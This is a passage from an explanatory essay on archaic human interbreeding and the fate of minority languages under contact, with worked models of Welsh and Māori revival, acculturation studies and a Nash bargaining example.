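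An earlier analysis of ancient Europeans had seemed to show Neanderthal ancestry declining over 45,000 years. Petr and colleagues traced this apparent decline to how the ancestry was measured. The earlier researchers had compared Europeans with different African populations and counted any ancestry that did not look East African as archaic. But people from western Eurasia later moved into Africa and had children there, which made recent Europeans look more African and so less Neanderthal. When Petr and colleagues measured the ancestry directly, using two Neanderthal genomes, the decline disappeared. They had few very old genomes, so they could not rule out a fall of about half a percentage point.

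Leonardo Iasi and colleagues confirmed the general picture in 2024 with more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes. They dated most of the mixing to between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago and found that most selection, both for and against Neanderthal variants, followed soon afterwards. A woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, who lived more than 45,000 years ago, already had only about 3% Neanderthal ancestry, according to *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*. Nobody has yet sequenced a genome from the first ten generations after mixing, so estimates of the early drop in Neanderthal ancestry still depend on models. The evidence for later stability is stronger, and it suggests that a small genetic trace can last for tens of thousands of years once selection has removed the most harmful variants.

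### The deserts

Some parts of the genome have practically no Neanderthal DNA in anyone alive today. Geneticists call the longest of these stretches deserts. *Natural selection and demography in ancient human introgression* (Petr, 2021) explains that deserts are too long to be a likely result of chance, and that they also lack Denisovan DNA in populations that mixed with Denisovans. This suggests unusually strong selection. Perhaps some archaic variants worked badly in combination with modern human ones. Low recombination may also have played a part, since some deserts lie where recombination is rare, as *Our Tangled Family Tree* notes. In those regions, a single harmful variant can take a lot of harmless DNA with it when it disappears.

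Outside the deserts, selection seems to have acted mainly on how genes are controlled. Petr and colleagues found about 1.9% Neanderthal ancestry in DNA that codes for proteins, the same as in the stretches between genes. The figure was only 1.15% in promoters, which help to switch genes on, and 0.95% in stretches that have changed little during primate evolution. The simulations don't match this pattern, because they put the harmful variants in protein-coding DNA and predict a much smaller reduction in a different place. Modern humans still appear to have lost harmful variants in bulk, but the models are wrong about where many of those variants were.

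So the DNA that survives comes disproportionately from parts of the genome where a difference has little effect. The Neanderthal contribution to living people may well be less than 2% when measured by its effects on the body.

### Why Tibetans kept a Denisovan gene

A few archaic variants became more common because they were useful. Likely examples affect immunity, skin and hair, metabolism and the response to oxygen, according to *Quantifying the contribution of Neanderthal introgression to the heritability of complex traits*. Neanderthals and Denisovans had lived in Europe and Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, so modern humans who arrived later could gain adaptations by interbreeding that would otherwise have taken many generations to evolve.

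The best-known example is a version of the gene EPAS1 in Tibetans. When oxygen is scarce, EPAS1 helps switch on the production of red blood cells. This is useful at first, but over years the extra cells thicken the blood and can strain the heart and complicate pregnancies. The Tibetan version weakens the response, so people can live at 4,000 metres without very thick blood. Emilia Huerta-Sánchez and colleagues showed in 2014 that the stretch of DNA around it closely matches the Denisovan genome. Most Tibetans have this version, but it is rare among their lowland neighbours, the Han Chinese.

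Xinjun Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the variant entered the ancestors of Tibetans about 48,000 years ago, but that selection in its favour began only about 9,000 years ago. Both dates have wide margins of error. For most of the time in between, the variant was probably rare and chance had not yet removed it.

A modest advantage can explain the rest. Suppose 1% of a population's copies of the gene are the useful version, and each of them gives a 2% advantage. The ratio of useful to other copies then grows by a factor of 1.02 each generation. To reach 80%, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 4:1, a factor of 396. That takes ln 396 / ln 1.02, or about 300 generations, which is roughly 7,500 years at 25 years per generation.

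The variant became common because it was useful to the people who now had it, in the place where they now lived. The Denisovans had been gone for a long time when selection began, and the variant would have spread just as fast if it had arisen by mutation in a Tibetan family instead of coming from Denisovans. It was less useful to the Han Chinese, who had many of the same ancestors.

### When modern human genes entered the Neanderthals

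Long before the mixing of about 50,000 years ago, relatives of early modern humans had children with Neanderthals, and this earlier mixing changed Neanderthal DNA. Across most of the genome, Neanderthals and Denisovans are each other's closest relatives. But in *The evolutionary history of Neanderthal and Denisovan Y chromosomes*, Petr, Hajdinjak and colleagues (2020) studied three Neanderthal and two Denisovan men and found that Neanderthal Y chromosomes are closer to ours than to those of Denisovans. The Denisovan line separated from ours about 700,000 years ago, roughly when the populations did, but the Neanderthal line separated only about 370,000 years ago. Massilani and colleagues have since put the second date at 395,000 years, give or take 44,000.

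Mitochondrial DNA shows the same pattern. Early Neanderthals at Sima de los Huesos in Spain had a type similar to that of the Denisovans, while later Neanderthals had one closer to ours. *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary* (Posth et al., 2017) dates the deepest known split within the newer type to about 270,000 years ago, so that type had probably reached the Neanderthals by then.

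Yet the newcomers left little DNA elsewhere. In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, Li, Comi and colleagues (2024) compared three Neanderthal genomes with those of 2,000 living people and estimated that 2.5 to 3.7% of Neanderthal DNA came from modern humans. They identified two periods of early contact, which Smithsonian magazine's *Early humans migrated out of Africa several times* gives as 200,000 to 250,000 and 100,000 to 120,000 years ago. Accounting for this DNA also lowered their estimate of the Neanderthal population size, because some of the genetic variety in Neanderthals had come from modern humans.

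Without a fitness advantage, newcomers who make up a few per cent of a population have only a few per cent chance of eventually supplying all its Y chromosomes. Each type's chance of taking over equals its initial share, as with the groups in Neves and Serva's model. Petr's simulations, which start with 5% modern human Y chromosomes, show how much a small difference in fitness changes that chance.

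| Disadvantage of the Neanderthal Y chromosome | Chance that the modern human type replaces it |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 2% | 50% |

Most of the Y chromosome does not recombine, so a son inherits its harmful mutations together. Selection can't remove them and keep the rest of the chromosome, as it can elsewhere in the genome. A small population might accumulate enough harmful mutations on its Y chromosome that a healthier one from outside could replace it. Petr suspects an effect on male fertility, according to the Max Planck Society's *Y chromosomes of Neandertals and Denisovans now sequenced*, but nobody has found which mutations would have caused it.

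In *Hypothesis*, the geneticist David Reich doubts this explanation. Without selection, the chance that both the Y chromosome and the mitochondrial DNA would be replaced is 5% × 5%, or one in 400. Selection would improve those odds, but Reich notes that elsewhere in the Neanderthal genome, modern human DNA is scarcest in the regions that matter most. If modern human genes were generally healthier, one would expect the opposite. He also calculated how quickly harmful mutations would build up in mitochondrial DNA, and found it hard to reach the roughly 5% disadvantage his model needs.

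Reich proposes that the newcomers were an expanding people who took in so many locals that their descendants, the later Neanderthals, had about 95% local ancestry. In his simulation, a child belongs to the father's group, the newcomers can live at twice the density of the locals, and local women keep joining the newcomers along the advancing frontier. The newcomers' Y chromosome survives because fathers pass on group membership, while most of their other DNA is replaced by local DNA. Their mitochondrial DNA nearly always disappears too, unless selection favours it. If mothers pass on membership instead, the newcomers' Y chromosome is the one likely to be lost. Reich's account can therefore explain the survival of either the Y chromosome or the mitochondrial DNA, but the survival of the other still needs an explanation.

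The two accounts differ over who was dominant. In Petr's, Neanderthals absorbed some outsiders and remained Neanderthals. In Reich's, the outsiders took over the territory and kept their toolmaking, but the locals contributed 95% of the genes despite losing as a group. DNA alone can't show which account is right, since the same percentages fit either history.

On either account, Neanderthals with the new Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA lived on for well over 100,000 years. If Petr is right, a lineage can lose its original Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA, which geneticists most often use to trace it, and still continue as a distinct population. The Neanderthals may have benefited from the mixing. Juric and colleagues point out that a small population with many harmful variants should gain from a larger one's genes, and conservationists use this effect when they bring outside animals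 into an inbred population. But the scarcity of modern human DNA in important regions of their genome suggests that any benefit to Neanderthals was limited.

### Who had children with whom

*Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased* (Platt, Harris and Tishkoff, 2026) used the same early contact to explain why living people have so little Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome. Selection might have removed it, or Neanderthal men might have had children with modern human women more often than modern human men did with Neanderthal women. A mother passes an X chromosome to every child, but a father passes his only to his daughters, so fewer Neanderthal X chromosomes would have entered the modern human population.

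The same pairing should leave extra modern human DNA on the X chromosomes of Neanderthals. Platt and colleagues found a 62% excess there compared with the other chromosomes. The anthropologist John Hawks takes this as strong evidence that the two populations were not becoming separate species (Hawks, *Matrilineal networks may be the key to understanding Neanderthal mixture*). If hybrids had had fertility problems, which are usually worst in males, both populations should have lost foreign X chromosomes, but the modern human X did well in both.

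The excess is larger than a simple inflow of women can explain. Mothers supply two-thirds of a population's X chromosomes and half of its other chromosomes. If all the newcomers were women, their share on the X would be (2/3) / (1/2), or 1.33 times their share elsewhere, an excess of 33%. Platt and colleagues conclude from their models that a lasting mate preference is the simplest explanation, though Beckwith reports in *Early Neanderthal-Human interbreeding was strongly sex biased* that they can't exclude an important role for migration. "Preference" here means only that some pairings produced more children than others, regardless of whether men, women or both did the choosing.

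Reich is unconvinced by the measurement. Four other chromosomes have higher estimates of modern human ancestry than the X, and the methods miss much of that ancestry, probably at different rates on different chromosomes. Only a handful of good Neanderthal genomes are available. The pairing can't have been exclusive in any case, because Neanderthals could get a modern human Y chromosome only from a modern human father or his male descendants.

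If the bias was real and also held 50,000 years ago, it would help explain why living people have no Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, because children of modern human mothers inherited their mothers' type. It would not explain why Neanderthal Y chromosomes are also missing, though a type that starts at a few per cent often dies out by chance.

*A maternal-fetal PIEZO1 incompatibility as a barrier to Neanderthal-modern human admixture* (2025) suggests that a red blood cell gene caused miscarriages in women of mixed descent. The Neanderthal variant of this gene probably made red blood cells bind oxygen more tightly. A woman with one Neanderthal and one modern human copy might therefore deliver too little oxygen to a fetus with two modern human copies. The researchers used a drug to reproduce the tighter binding in human red blood cells, but they could not observe any such pregnancy.

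If the mechanism worked as the researchers describe, a mixed woman would have faced the danger in about half of her pregnancies with a partner who had two modern human copies, and in none with a partner who had two Neanderthal copies. The problem would therefore have done most harm in modern human groups, where it would have removed the Neanderthal variant. The variant is almost absent today, but so are many other Neanderthal variants that had nothing to do with pregnancy. The researchers also suggest that the problem hastened the Neanderthals' extinction. That would have required many women of mixed descent to live in Neanderthal groups, but the late Neanderthals studied so far show no recent modern human ancestry.

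### Mixed and unmixed lineages compared

*Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and disappeared around 50,000 years ago. Nobody has recovered its DNA. When Serena Tucci and colleagues (2018) examined the genomes of short-statured people who live near the cave where archaeologists found its remains, they detected Neanderthal and Denisovan ancestry but none from another archaic group. *Homo floresiensis* may have had no children with modern humans, or may never have met them. It is therefore a poor control case, but it is an example of a lineage that disappeared without known mixing.

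| Lineage | Trace | Group continuity | Influence | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals, after mixing about 50,000 years ago | About 2% of DNA outside Africa | Ended about 40,000 years ago | None today; unknown during contact | Many living descendants; possible harm to early mixed children |
| Denisovans | Up to 6% of DNA in parts of Oceania; EPAS1 in Tibetans | Ended; date uncertain | None today; unknown during contact | Many living descendants, some with useful variants |
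| Neanderthals, after the earlier contact (Petr's account) | Most of their DNA, but not their Y chromosome or mitochondrial DNA | Continued for well over 100,000 years | Unknown | Possible benefit from healthier genes |
| Early modern humans who joined them (Petr's account) | A few per cent of Neanderthal DNA, plus the Y chromosome and mitochondrial DNA | No known separate group lasted in Neanderthal territory | Unknown | Unknown |
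| *Homo floresiensis* | None known | Ended about 50,000 years ago | None today; no known contact | No known living descendants |

The influence column is nearly empty because DNA can't show who influenced a group's decisions. A Neanderthal father in a modern human camp might have decided where everyone hunted, or might have had no say at all, and his descendants' DNA would look the same.

Even when DNA from one lineage spreads through another population, it lasts only as long as that population has descendants. Two Neanderthals who lived in the Altai more than 100,000 years ago had Denisovan ancestors, but Massilani and colleagues found no clear sign of recent Denisovan ancestry in the western Neanderthals who later replaced them. The woman from Zlatý kůň belonged to a population that left no detectable descendants among later Europeans or Asians, so its Neanderthal DNA disappeared with it.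 The modern human Y chromosome that had spread through the Neanderthals died out with the last Neanderthal men.

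## How a minority language or culture is lost or kept under contact

What happens to a weaker lineage's DNA is a poor guide to what happens to its culture, because children get all their genes from two parents but can learn a language from anyone. A community can switch languages within a few generations without any change in its ancestry, and newcomers can adopt a local custom without having any local ancestors.

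### Where ancestry and culture part ways

Between about 2500 and 2000 BCE, people with ancestors from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved into Iberia, today's Spain and Portugal. A team led by the geneticist Iñigo Olalde estimated in 2019 that they replaced about 40% of the peninsula's ancestry and nearly all of its Y chromosomes. If every father in one generation were a newcomer and every mother a local, the children would have 50% newcomer ancestry and no local Y chromosomes. The figures therefore suggest that most of the newcomers who left descendants were men. The evidence for the Y-chromosome change is stronger than the evidence for the 40% estimate. *Human Genomic Diversity Where the Mediterranean Joins the Atlantic* describes the 40% estimate as a challenge to earlier studies of ancient DNA, which had found only a limited contribution from the steppe. In *The population genomics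 of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, all three Bronze Age men from Portugal had a type of Y chromosome that differed from those of the earlier farmers, and about 87% of Basque men have that type today.

Yet the Basques speak a language unrelated to Spanish, French or any other in the Indo-European family, which many researchers think the steppe migrations brought to western Europe. Perhaps the newcomers' sons grew up among their mothers' relatives and spoke as they did. Nobody wrote anything down in Iberia at the time, so this is a guess. Basque also survived the Roman conquest, after which Latin replaced every other early language of the peninsula. The Basques' narrow mountain valleys may have helped their language survive.

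The forest foragers of Central Africa are the reverse case. *Deep history of cultural and linguistic evolution among Central African hunter-gatherers* (Padilla-Iglesias, Blanco-Portillo et al., 2024) compares ten groups, some about 2,000 km apart. The 13 languages they speak, from three families, all came from neighbouring farmers. Many are Bantu languages, which farmers carried out of western Africa in a migration that began 4,000 to 5,000 years ago.

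To find out whether the foragers had borrowed the rest of their culture, the team recorded which of 44 types of musical instrument each group has. They also separated each group's forager DNA from the DNA it had inherited from Bantu-speaking farmers. Groups with similar forager DNA tended to have similar instruments (a correlation of 0.42), but similarity in the farmers' DNA had almost no correlation with similarity in instruments (−0.01). If the instruments had come from the farmers along with the genes, the second correlation should have been strong. Some of the instruments' names seem to be old too. Foragers in different groups share 23 names, 15 of which are unknown among the neighbouring farmers. *Ngbídí*, a two-stringed musical bow that only women play, has versions of the same name on both sides of the Congo Basin.

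The sample is only ten groups. Nobody can date the instruments directly, so some of the words may have spread among foragers after the farmers arrived. But the foragers are still distinct peoples with much of their own ancestry, so a group can survive losing its language.

### Three thousand years in the wetlands

In most of Europe, the spread of farming between 6500 and 4000 BCE replaced 70 to 100% of the local hunter-gatherer ancestry. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the wetlands and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, hunter-gatherer ancestry stayed close to 50% for about three thousand years longer than in most other regions.

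These people had contact with farmers. All 43 of the earlier men tested had Y chromosomes of types common among hunter-gatherers, but 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. Women from farming communities had apparently joined the wetland groups and had children there. The groups kept the children and probably learned about farming from the mothers. The opposite may have happened to the Neanderthals, whose mixed children perhaps grew up with modern humans.

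Geography probably protected the wetland villagers. The first farmers wanted fertile, well-drained soil, and the wetlands had little of it, though they had plenty of fish and game. Local people could adopt as much farming as suited them. When the Corded Ware culture spread from the east after 3000 BCE, the villagers took up its pottery but not its burial customs. The three people from these villages whose DNA survives had no more than 16% ancestry from the newcomers.

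This ended around 2500 BCE, when people who used Bell Beaker pottery appeared in the region with only 13 to 18% local ancestry. Related groups crossed to Britain, where they replaced 90 to 100% of the ancestry of the earlier farmers. Olalde and colleagues don't know what set off the movement. Several centuries may separate the last villagers sampled from the first Beaker users, so the change could have been gradual. Farming had also become more intensive after about 3000 BCE, when the ard, a simple plough, came into use. If that made the wetlands more attractive to outsiders, their inhabitants had been safe only while nobody else wanted the land. Their protection would then have failed once its original conditions changed, though a delay of three thousand years was still valuable.

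In Britain, people kept building in the old tradition at Stonehenge and Avebury until about 2200 BCE, well after the newcomers arrived. The earlier population may have lasted longer than the DNA suggests, since they cremated their dead and cremated bones yield little DNA. Or the newcomers may have adopted the monuments of the people they were replacing.

### Why one language takes over

For modern languages, there are counts of speakers over many decades, whereas prehistoric cases show only the beginning and the end. *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (Abrams and Strogatz, 2003) used these counts to test a simple model of language shift.

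In the model, everyone speaks either X or Y. The fraction who speak X is x, and the rest, 1 − x, speak Y. Each language attracts speakers of the other, and its pull depends on two things. One is how many people already speak it. The other is its status, meaning the social and economic opportunities it offers. Status is relative, so if X has status s, Y has 1 − s. The rates are:

- Each speaker of Y switches to X at the rate c · s · x^a.
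- Each speaker of X switches to Y at the rate c · (1 − s) · (1 − x)^a.

The constant c sets the speed. The exponent a determines how strongly people respond to numbers. The change in x is the arrivals minus the departures:

dx/dt = (1 − x) · c · s · x^a − x · c · (1 − s) · (1 − x)^a

Abrams and Strogatz fitted this model to data from 42 regions, including parts of Wales, Scotland and Peru. The exponent was unexpectedly similar across regions, averaging 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With an exponent of 1.31, a language that loses half its speakers becomes about 60% less attractive to new ones.

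Dividing the arrivals by the departures shows why the two languages cannot coexist for long:

arrivals / departures = s/(1 − s) × (x/(1 − x))^(a − 1)

When a is greater than 1, this ratio rises as x rises. Arrivals and departures balance at one point, but that balance is unstable. If a few speakers leave, the ratio drops below 1 and more follow, while if a few join, it rises above 1 and the language keeps growing. Only x = 0 and x = 1 are stable. If a were below 1, the ratio would fall as x rose, so small languages would recover and both would last. The prediction therefore depends on people being drawn to the larger language more than in proportion to its size. Given the standard deviation, some of the 42 regions may have had values of a close to 1.

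Suppose that 60% of a region speaks X, but X has the lower status, 0.4, and c is 0.1 per year.

1. The pull of X on each speaker of Y is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6^1.31, or about 0.0205 per year. Since 40% of people speak Y, X gains 0.82% of the population in a year.
2. The pull of Y on each speaker of X is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4^1.31, or about 0.0181 per year. Since 60% of people speak X, it loses 1.08%.
3. X therefore shrinks by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. As it shrinks its pull weakens, and the loss grows to about half a point a year.
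4. After roughly 70 years, 30% of people speak X. After about 110 years, 10% do.

The majority language, X, disappears because of its low status. At a status of 0.4, it would survive only if more than about 79% of the region spoke it. Raising its status helps less the longer people wait. Once only 30% speak X, a status of 0.5, equal to Y's, would no longer save it, and it would need almost 0.57 just to keep that share.

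Abrams and Strogatz acknowledge that bilingual societies exist, but argue that in most of them the two populations lived apart until recently, so their languages have only just begun to compete. If they are right, the weaker languages in these societies survived because of that separation, and integration now threatens them.

In *Geographical modelling of language decline*, Brown and Wrathmall (2023) included distance in a different model, in which people adjust their speech to those who live near them. A stable border formed between English and Cornish when there was no bias towards English, but with enough bias Cornish always died out, as it did in reality around 1800. Minority languages also last longer in the countryside in this model, but that result follows from an assumption that people in thinly populated places are influenced over shorter distances. Brown and Wrathmall chose this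 assumption because it matches where minority languages survive, so the result is not independent evidence. They also cite work that links denser roads to greater danger for languages.

### What bilingual speakers change

The first model doesn't include bilingual speakers, although hundreds of thousands of people in Wales speak both Welsh and English. Mira and Paredes added a bilingual group in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (2005), with Galicia in mind, a region of northwest Spain where most people spoke both Galician and Castilian (Spanish).

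In these models, a switch mostly happens between generations, when a child grows up with a different language from the parent, because people seldom forget their mother tongue. In Mira and Paredes's model, when a speaker of only X switches, the result is a bilingual with probability k and a speaker of only Y with probability 1 − k. Bilinguals can also switch to a single language. If k is 0, the model reduces to the original and one language dies. If k is high enough, a stable bilingual group can exist, and the weaker language survives within it.

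How high k must be depends on the two languages' status. Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010), in *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, ran the model from thousands of starting points with the exponent at 1.31. They never found a stable bilingual group when k was below about 0.35. When k was 0.6 or more, greater inequality in status required a higher k. For some combinations of status and k, the outcome also depends on how many speakers each language has at the start. With status at 0.67 for the stronger language and k at 0.77, the weaker one either dies out or survives in a population where 60% speak only the stronger language, 36% speak both and 4% speak only the weaker. In that surviving population, nearly all speakers of the weaker language are bilingual, compared with fewer than half of those who speak the stronger one.

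The best fit for Galicia gave Galician a status of 0.26 and k a value of 0.80, just outside the range where both languages last. Mira and colleagues predict that Galician will eventually disappear, but very slowly. By the end of this century, they expect about half the population to be bilingual and half to speak only Castilian, and they don't expect the bilinguals to disappear within the next century. Their model holds status constant, although Spain made Galician an official language of the region after 1978, and it leaves out migration and differences in birth rates.

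Mira and Paredes interpret k as the similarity of the two languages, because Galician and Castilian are close enough for speakers of one to learn the other easily. But they estimated k from the numbers of speakers, without comparing grammar or vocabulary. *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012) points out that people may also become bilingual because they need both languages for work or because social policy pushes them to. Schools can therefore raise k even for a language like Welsh, which is very different from English.

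The model in *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (2025) makes different assumptions, and some of its simulated bilingual populations settle at a constant size while others grow and shrink in cycles. These simulations illustrate what the equations allow and are not fitted to any real language. In theory, then, lasting bilingualism is possible but needs favourable conditions.

### Welsh: more pupils, fewer speakers

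Welsh and Māori have both had decades of official support. Britain gave Welsh equal status with English in public services in Wales in 1993, and Welsh became an official language there in 2011. Many schools teach in Welsh, and others teach it as a subject. New Zealand made Māori an official language in 1987, a few years after Māori communities began opening *kōhanga reo*, preschools where adults speak only Māori to the children.

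The census figures below come from the Welsh Government and from the *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* by Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, New Zealand's Māori language commission.

| Measure | Earlier censuses | Latest census |
|---|---|---|
| People who can speak Welsh in Wales | 922,100 (1921); 503,500 (1981); 562,000 (2011) | 538,300 (2021) |
| Share of the population of Wales | 19.0% (2011) | 17.8% (2021) |
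| Share of children aged 5 to 15 in Wales | 40.3% (2011) | 34.3% (2021) |
| People who can converse in te reo Māori | 160,527 (2001); 148,395 (2013) | 213,849 (2023) |
| Share of the population of New Zealand | 4.3% (2001); 3.5% (2013) | 4.3% (2023) |
| Share of people of Māori ethnicity | 24.8% (2001); 20.9% (2013) | 20.5% (2023) |

The number of Welsh speakers rose between 1981 and 2001. A model with fixed status would not predict that, but Abrams and Strogatz expected that policy could slow a decline by raising a language's status, as it had for French in Quebec. The number has since fallen again, and the 2021 share, 17.8% of the population, was the lowest in any census. A language with that share would need a status of 0.62 under their formula, well above its rival's, to hold steady. Status ranged from 0.26 to 0.46 in their published fits.

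Support for Welsh changed who speaks it. In 2011, adults over 75 were the most likely to speak Welsh, but by 2021 those aged 20 to 44 were, and more than half of all speakers were under 33, according to Welsh Government figures. Older people who had learned Welsh at home were dying, and younger people, many of whom had learned it at school, were partly replacing them. In 3.4% of households, a child could speak Welsh but no adult could.

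However, what children learn at school does not always last. In 2011, about 40% of schoolchildren could reportedly speak Welsh. Children aged 6 to 9 that year were 16 to 19 in 2021, when only 27.5% of that age group said they could. Some of this drop may come from who filled in the form, because parents usually answer for young children while older teenagers can judge for themselves. Young people moving in and out of Wales may also have affected the figure. The fall among children between the two censuses is hard to interpret too, because it relies on parents' answers and the pandemic had closed schools for long periods before the 2021 count. The share of pupils taught Welsh as a first language rose over the decade, from 19.8% to 21.7%.

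Children can also learn Welsh at home. In a separate bulletin on households, the Welsh Government reports that when both adults in a couple household spoke Welsh, 80.7% of the children aged three and four could speak it. When only one adult did, the figure was 40.4%, down from 45.4% in 2011. Per Welsh-speaking parent, however, the two kinds of couple produce about the same number of new speakers. If every couple has two children, two Welsh-speaking parents raise about 1.61 speakers, or 0.81 each, and a Welsh speaker whose partner doesn't speak it also raises about 0.81. At that rate, the number of speakers falls by about a fifth per generation unless schools make up the difference.

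A gene loses no copies when its carriers marry non-carriers, and a language can behave the same way. Mixed marriages would not reduce the number of speakers if half of the children learned the language. In Wales fewer than half do, and some children of two Welsh-speaking parents don't learn it either. Parents may be passing on even less Welsh than this suggests, since some of the children who speak it will have learned it at nursery.

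Migration also lowers the share of people in Wales who speak Welsh. More people moved into Wales than left between 2011 and 2021, and those born elsewhere are much less likely to speak the language. The areas where Welsh is the normal language are shrinking. The share of Welsh speakers living in a neighbourhood where most people spoke it fell from 32% in 2011 to 27% in 2021. Cardiff, the capital, gained about 6,000 speakers over the same period, but they live among an English-speaking majority. If people mainly use the language of those around them, as in Brown and Wrathmall's model, a speaker in Cardiff will have fewer occasions to use Welsh than one in a village in the northwest.

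The size of the decline depends on the source. According to the Welsh Government's *Chief Statistician’s update* (2022), a large household survey put the share of Welsh speakers at 29.2% at about the time of the census. Some people count knowing a few words as speaking a language, while others who use it regularly may not think they speak it well enough. The Welsh Government treats the census as authoritative and uses it to measure progress towards its target of a million speakers by 2050.

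### Māori: more speakers, a smaller share

The number of people who can converse in te reo Māori has recovered from its low in 2013 and is higher than at any earlier census in the series. But the number of Māori who speak it grew by 39% between 2001 and 2023, while the Māori population grew by about 69%.

The decline in the share of Māori who speak te reo also depends on who counts as Māori. The table uses ethnicity, which people choose for themselves. Among people of Māori descent, the share was almost flat, at 18.4% in 2013 and 18.6% in 2023, according to RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024). That comparison is uncertain because the counting method changed between the two censuses. Neither measure shows a recovery in the share of Māori who speak the language.

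The number of primary pupils taught at least half their lessons in te reo Māori rose from 14,890 in 2000 to 21,548 in 2024, and the number of secondary pupils rose from 1,634 to 5,577. But only 15.2% of Māori primary pupils and 7.3% of Māori secondary pupils were in such education in 2024. Many children therefore leave it when they reach secondary age, which is also when Welsh pupils seem to lose the language. The revival started in preschools, but the number of Māori-language early childhood centres fell from 565 in 2002 to 454 in 2023.

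Te Taura Whiri reports that people use te reo Māori more in public but less at home. In a 2023 survey, about 37% of people aged 25 to 34 said they spoke some Māori to children at home, but fewer than 4% spoke it at least as much as English. Many older people who grew up with the language are also dying. Among Māori aged 65 and over, the share who could speak it at least fairly well fell from 29% in 2013 to 20% in 2018.

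In 2024, 74% of adults surveyed agreed that the Māori language is an important part of New Zealand's culture, but only 48% were open to improving their own Māori. Treating status as a single number misses this difference, because people can admire a language without having a practical reason to speak it. In the model, a language attracts speakers only if people have a reason to take it up. Official recognition seems to have increased admiration for Māori more than the need to speak it.

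For both languages, official support coincided with a recovery in the number of speakers, and the revival among the young would be hard to explain without schools. Neither country has restored its language as the usual one at home. Nobody can know how many speakers there would be today without the schools, so some of the measures may have worked even where the numbers fell. Both recoveries still depend on public money and policy. Rawiri Wright, a Māori language educator, told RNZ that the language was still fragile and that the government of the day could undermine it. Families have not yet shown that they could replace government support if it were withdrawn.

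### Integration and the individual

Psychologists have studied contact between cultures mainly by asking how individuals cope with it. John Berry sorted members of minorities into four groups by whether they keep their heritage culture and whether they adopt the mainstream one. *Integration* means doing both, *assimilation* means only adopting the mainstream culture, *separation* means only keeping one's own, and *marginalisation* means doing neither. Berry's integration hypothesis is that people who do both will be best adapted. They should have better psychological health and manage better in daily life, perhaps because they have support from both communities.

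A 2013 review of 83 studies by Nguyen and Benet-Martínez seemed to confirm this, with a correlation of 0.50 between integration and adaptation. In *Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis*, Bierwiaczonek and Kunst (2021) found that this figure came from an unusual method rather than from averaging the studies. It was an estimate of how large the effect could be and still fit the evidence as well as no effect at all. When they averaged the same studies in the usual way, the correlation was a tiny 0.09. At that level, about 53% of the more integrated half of a population would also be in the better-adapted half, compared with 50% by chance.

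Even this small link might not mean that integration helps. Anxiety, for example, may make people less happy and also make it harder for them to take part in either culture. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst therefore collected 19 studies that followed 6,791 people over time, and tested whether those who were more integrated at one point were better adapted later, allowing for how well adapted they already were. The effects were close to zero and changed direction from one period to the next. The strongest result was that people who followed separation as a strategy managed slightly worse in the mainstream society later on. This is unsurprising, since managing well there includes things like school grades and social contacts in that society.

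Nineteen is a small number of studies, and most of the samples were international students or the children of migrants. Nearly 70% of participants counted as integrated, which left few others to compare them with. Berry and others still defend the hypothesis. In *Evaluating the integration hypothesis*, Abu-Rayya, Berry and colleagues reanalysed a large international study of young migrants and found support for it. But that study measured people only once, so it can't show whether integration improves their lives or whether people whose lives are going well integrate more easily. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst suggest paying more attention to discrimination, language barriers and social support than to how individuals relate to their two cultures.

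Even a strong result in Berry's favour would only be about welfare, because the studies measure outcomes such as depression, self-esteem and school performance. None of them measures a minority's say in joint decisions. A Welsh speaker's child who grows up with only English may have a good life, and the parents may have made a sensible choice, but if enough parents made it, Welsh would die out as a living language. Migrants are also an imperfect comparison for Welsh speakers or Māori, because a migrant's heritage language will usually survive in its home country even if migrants stop speaking it.

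Whether a group keeps its language is also a poor measure of its power. Most Manchus had stopped speaking Manchu while they still ruled China, and Māori have reserved seats in New Zealand's parliament whether or not their voters speak te reo.

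## Influence that rests on being needed

When two peoples disagree, who gets their way often depends on how badly each side needs the other. Sharing genes and languages, even for centuries, may not show which side will prevail. A group whose work the dominant side can't replace can ask for a say in return, as the mountain guides did when they got their veto over tolls. Their trouble began when a new tunnel reduced the need for guides.

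### A simple bargaining model

Suppose two sides can produce 100 units together. Each also has an outside option, meaning what it can get without the other's cooperation. The weaker side could get 10 on its own and the stronger side 20, so cooperating creates 70 units that would not otherwise exist. In the simplest version of a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side gets its outside option plus half of this extra amount. If V is what they produce together, and w and s are the outside options of the weaker and stronger sides, then:

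weaker side's amount = w + (V − w − s)/2 = (V + w − s)/2

The weaker side gets 10 + 35 = 45, and the stronger side gets the other 55.

Now suppose the stronger side finds a substitute for most of what the weaker side provides, and its outside option rises to 85. Cooperating now adds only 5 units, and the weaker side gets 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. This can happen even if the two sides remain as closely tied as before, with the same trade, marriages and treaties. Each one-unit rise in the stronger side's outside option reduces the weaker side's share by half a unit, until at 90 cooperating adds nothing.

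Splitting the gain in half is an assumption, and another reasonable assumption changes the timing. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that if the only harm in refusing an offer is lost time, an outside option matters only when it is worth more than what a side would get by staying. Two equally patient sides then split the 100 equally until one of them could get more than 50 by leaving. From then on, that side gets just enough to make it stay.

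| Stronger side's outside option | Weaker side gets, if they split the gain | Weaker side gets, if only a better offer counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 |
| 85 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 95 (no deal) | 10 | 10 |

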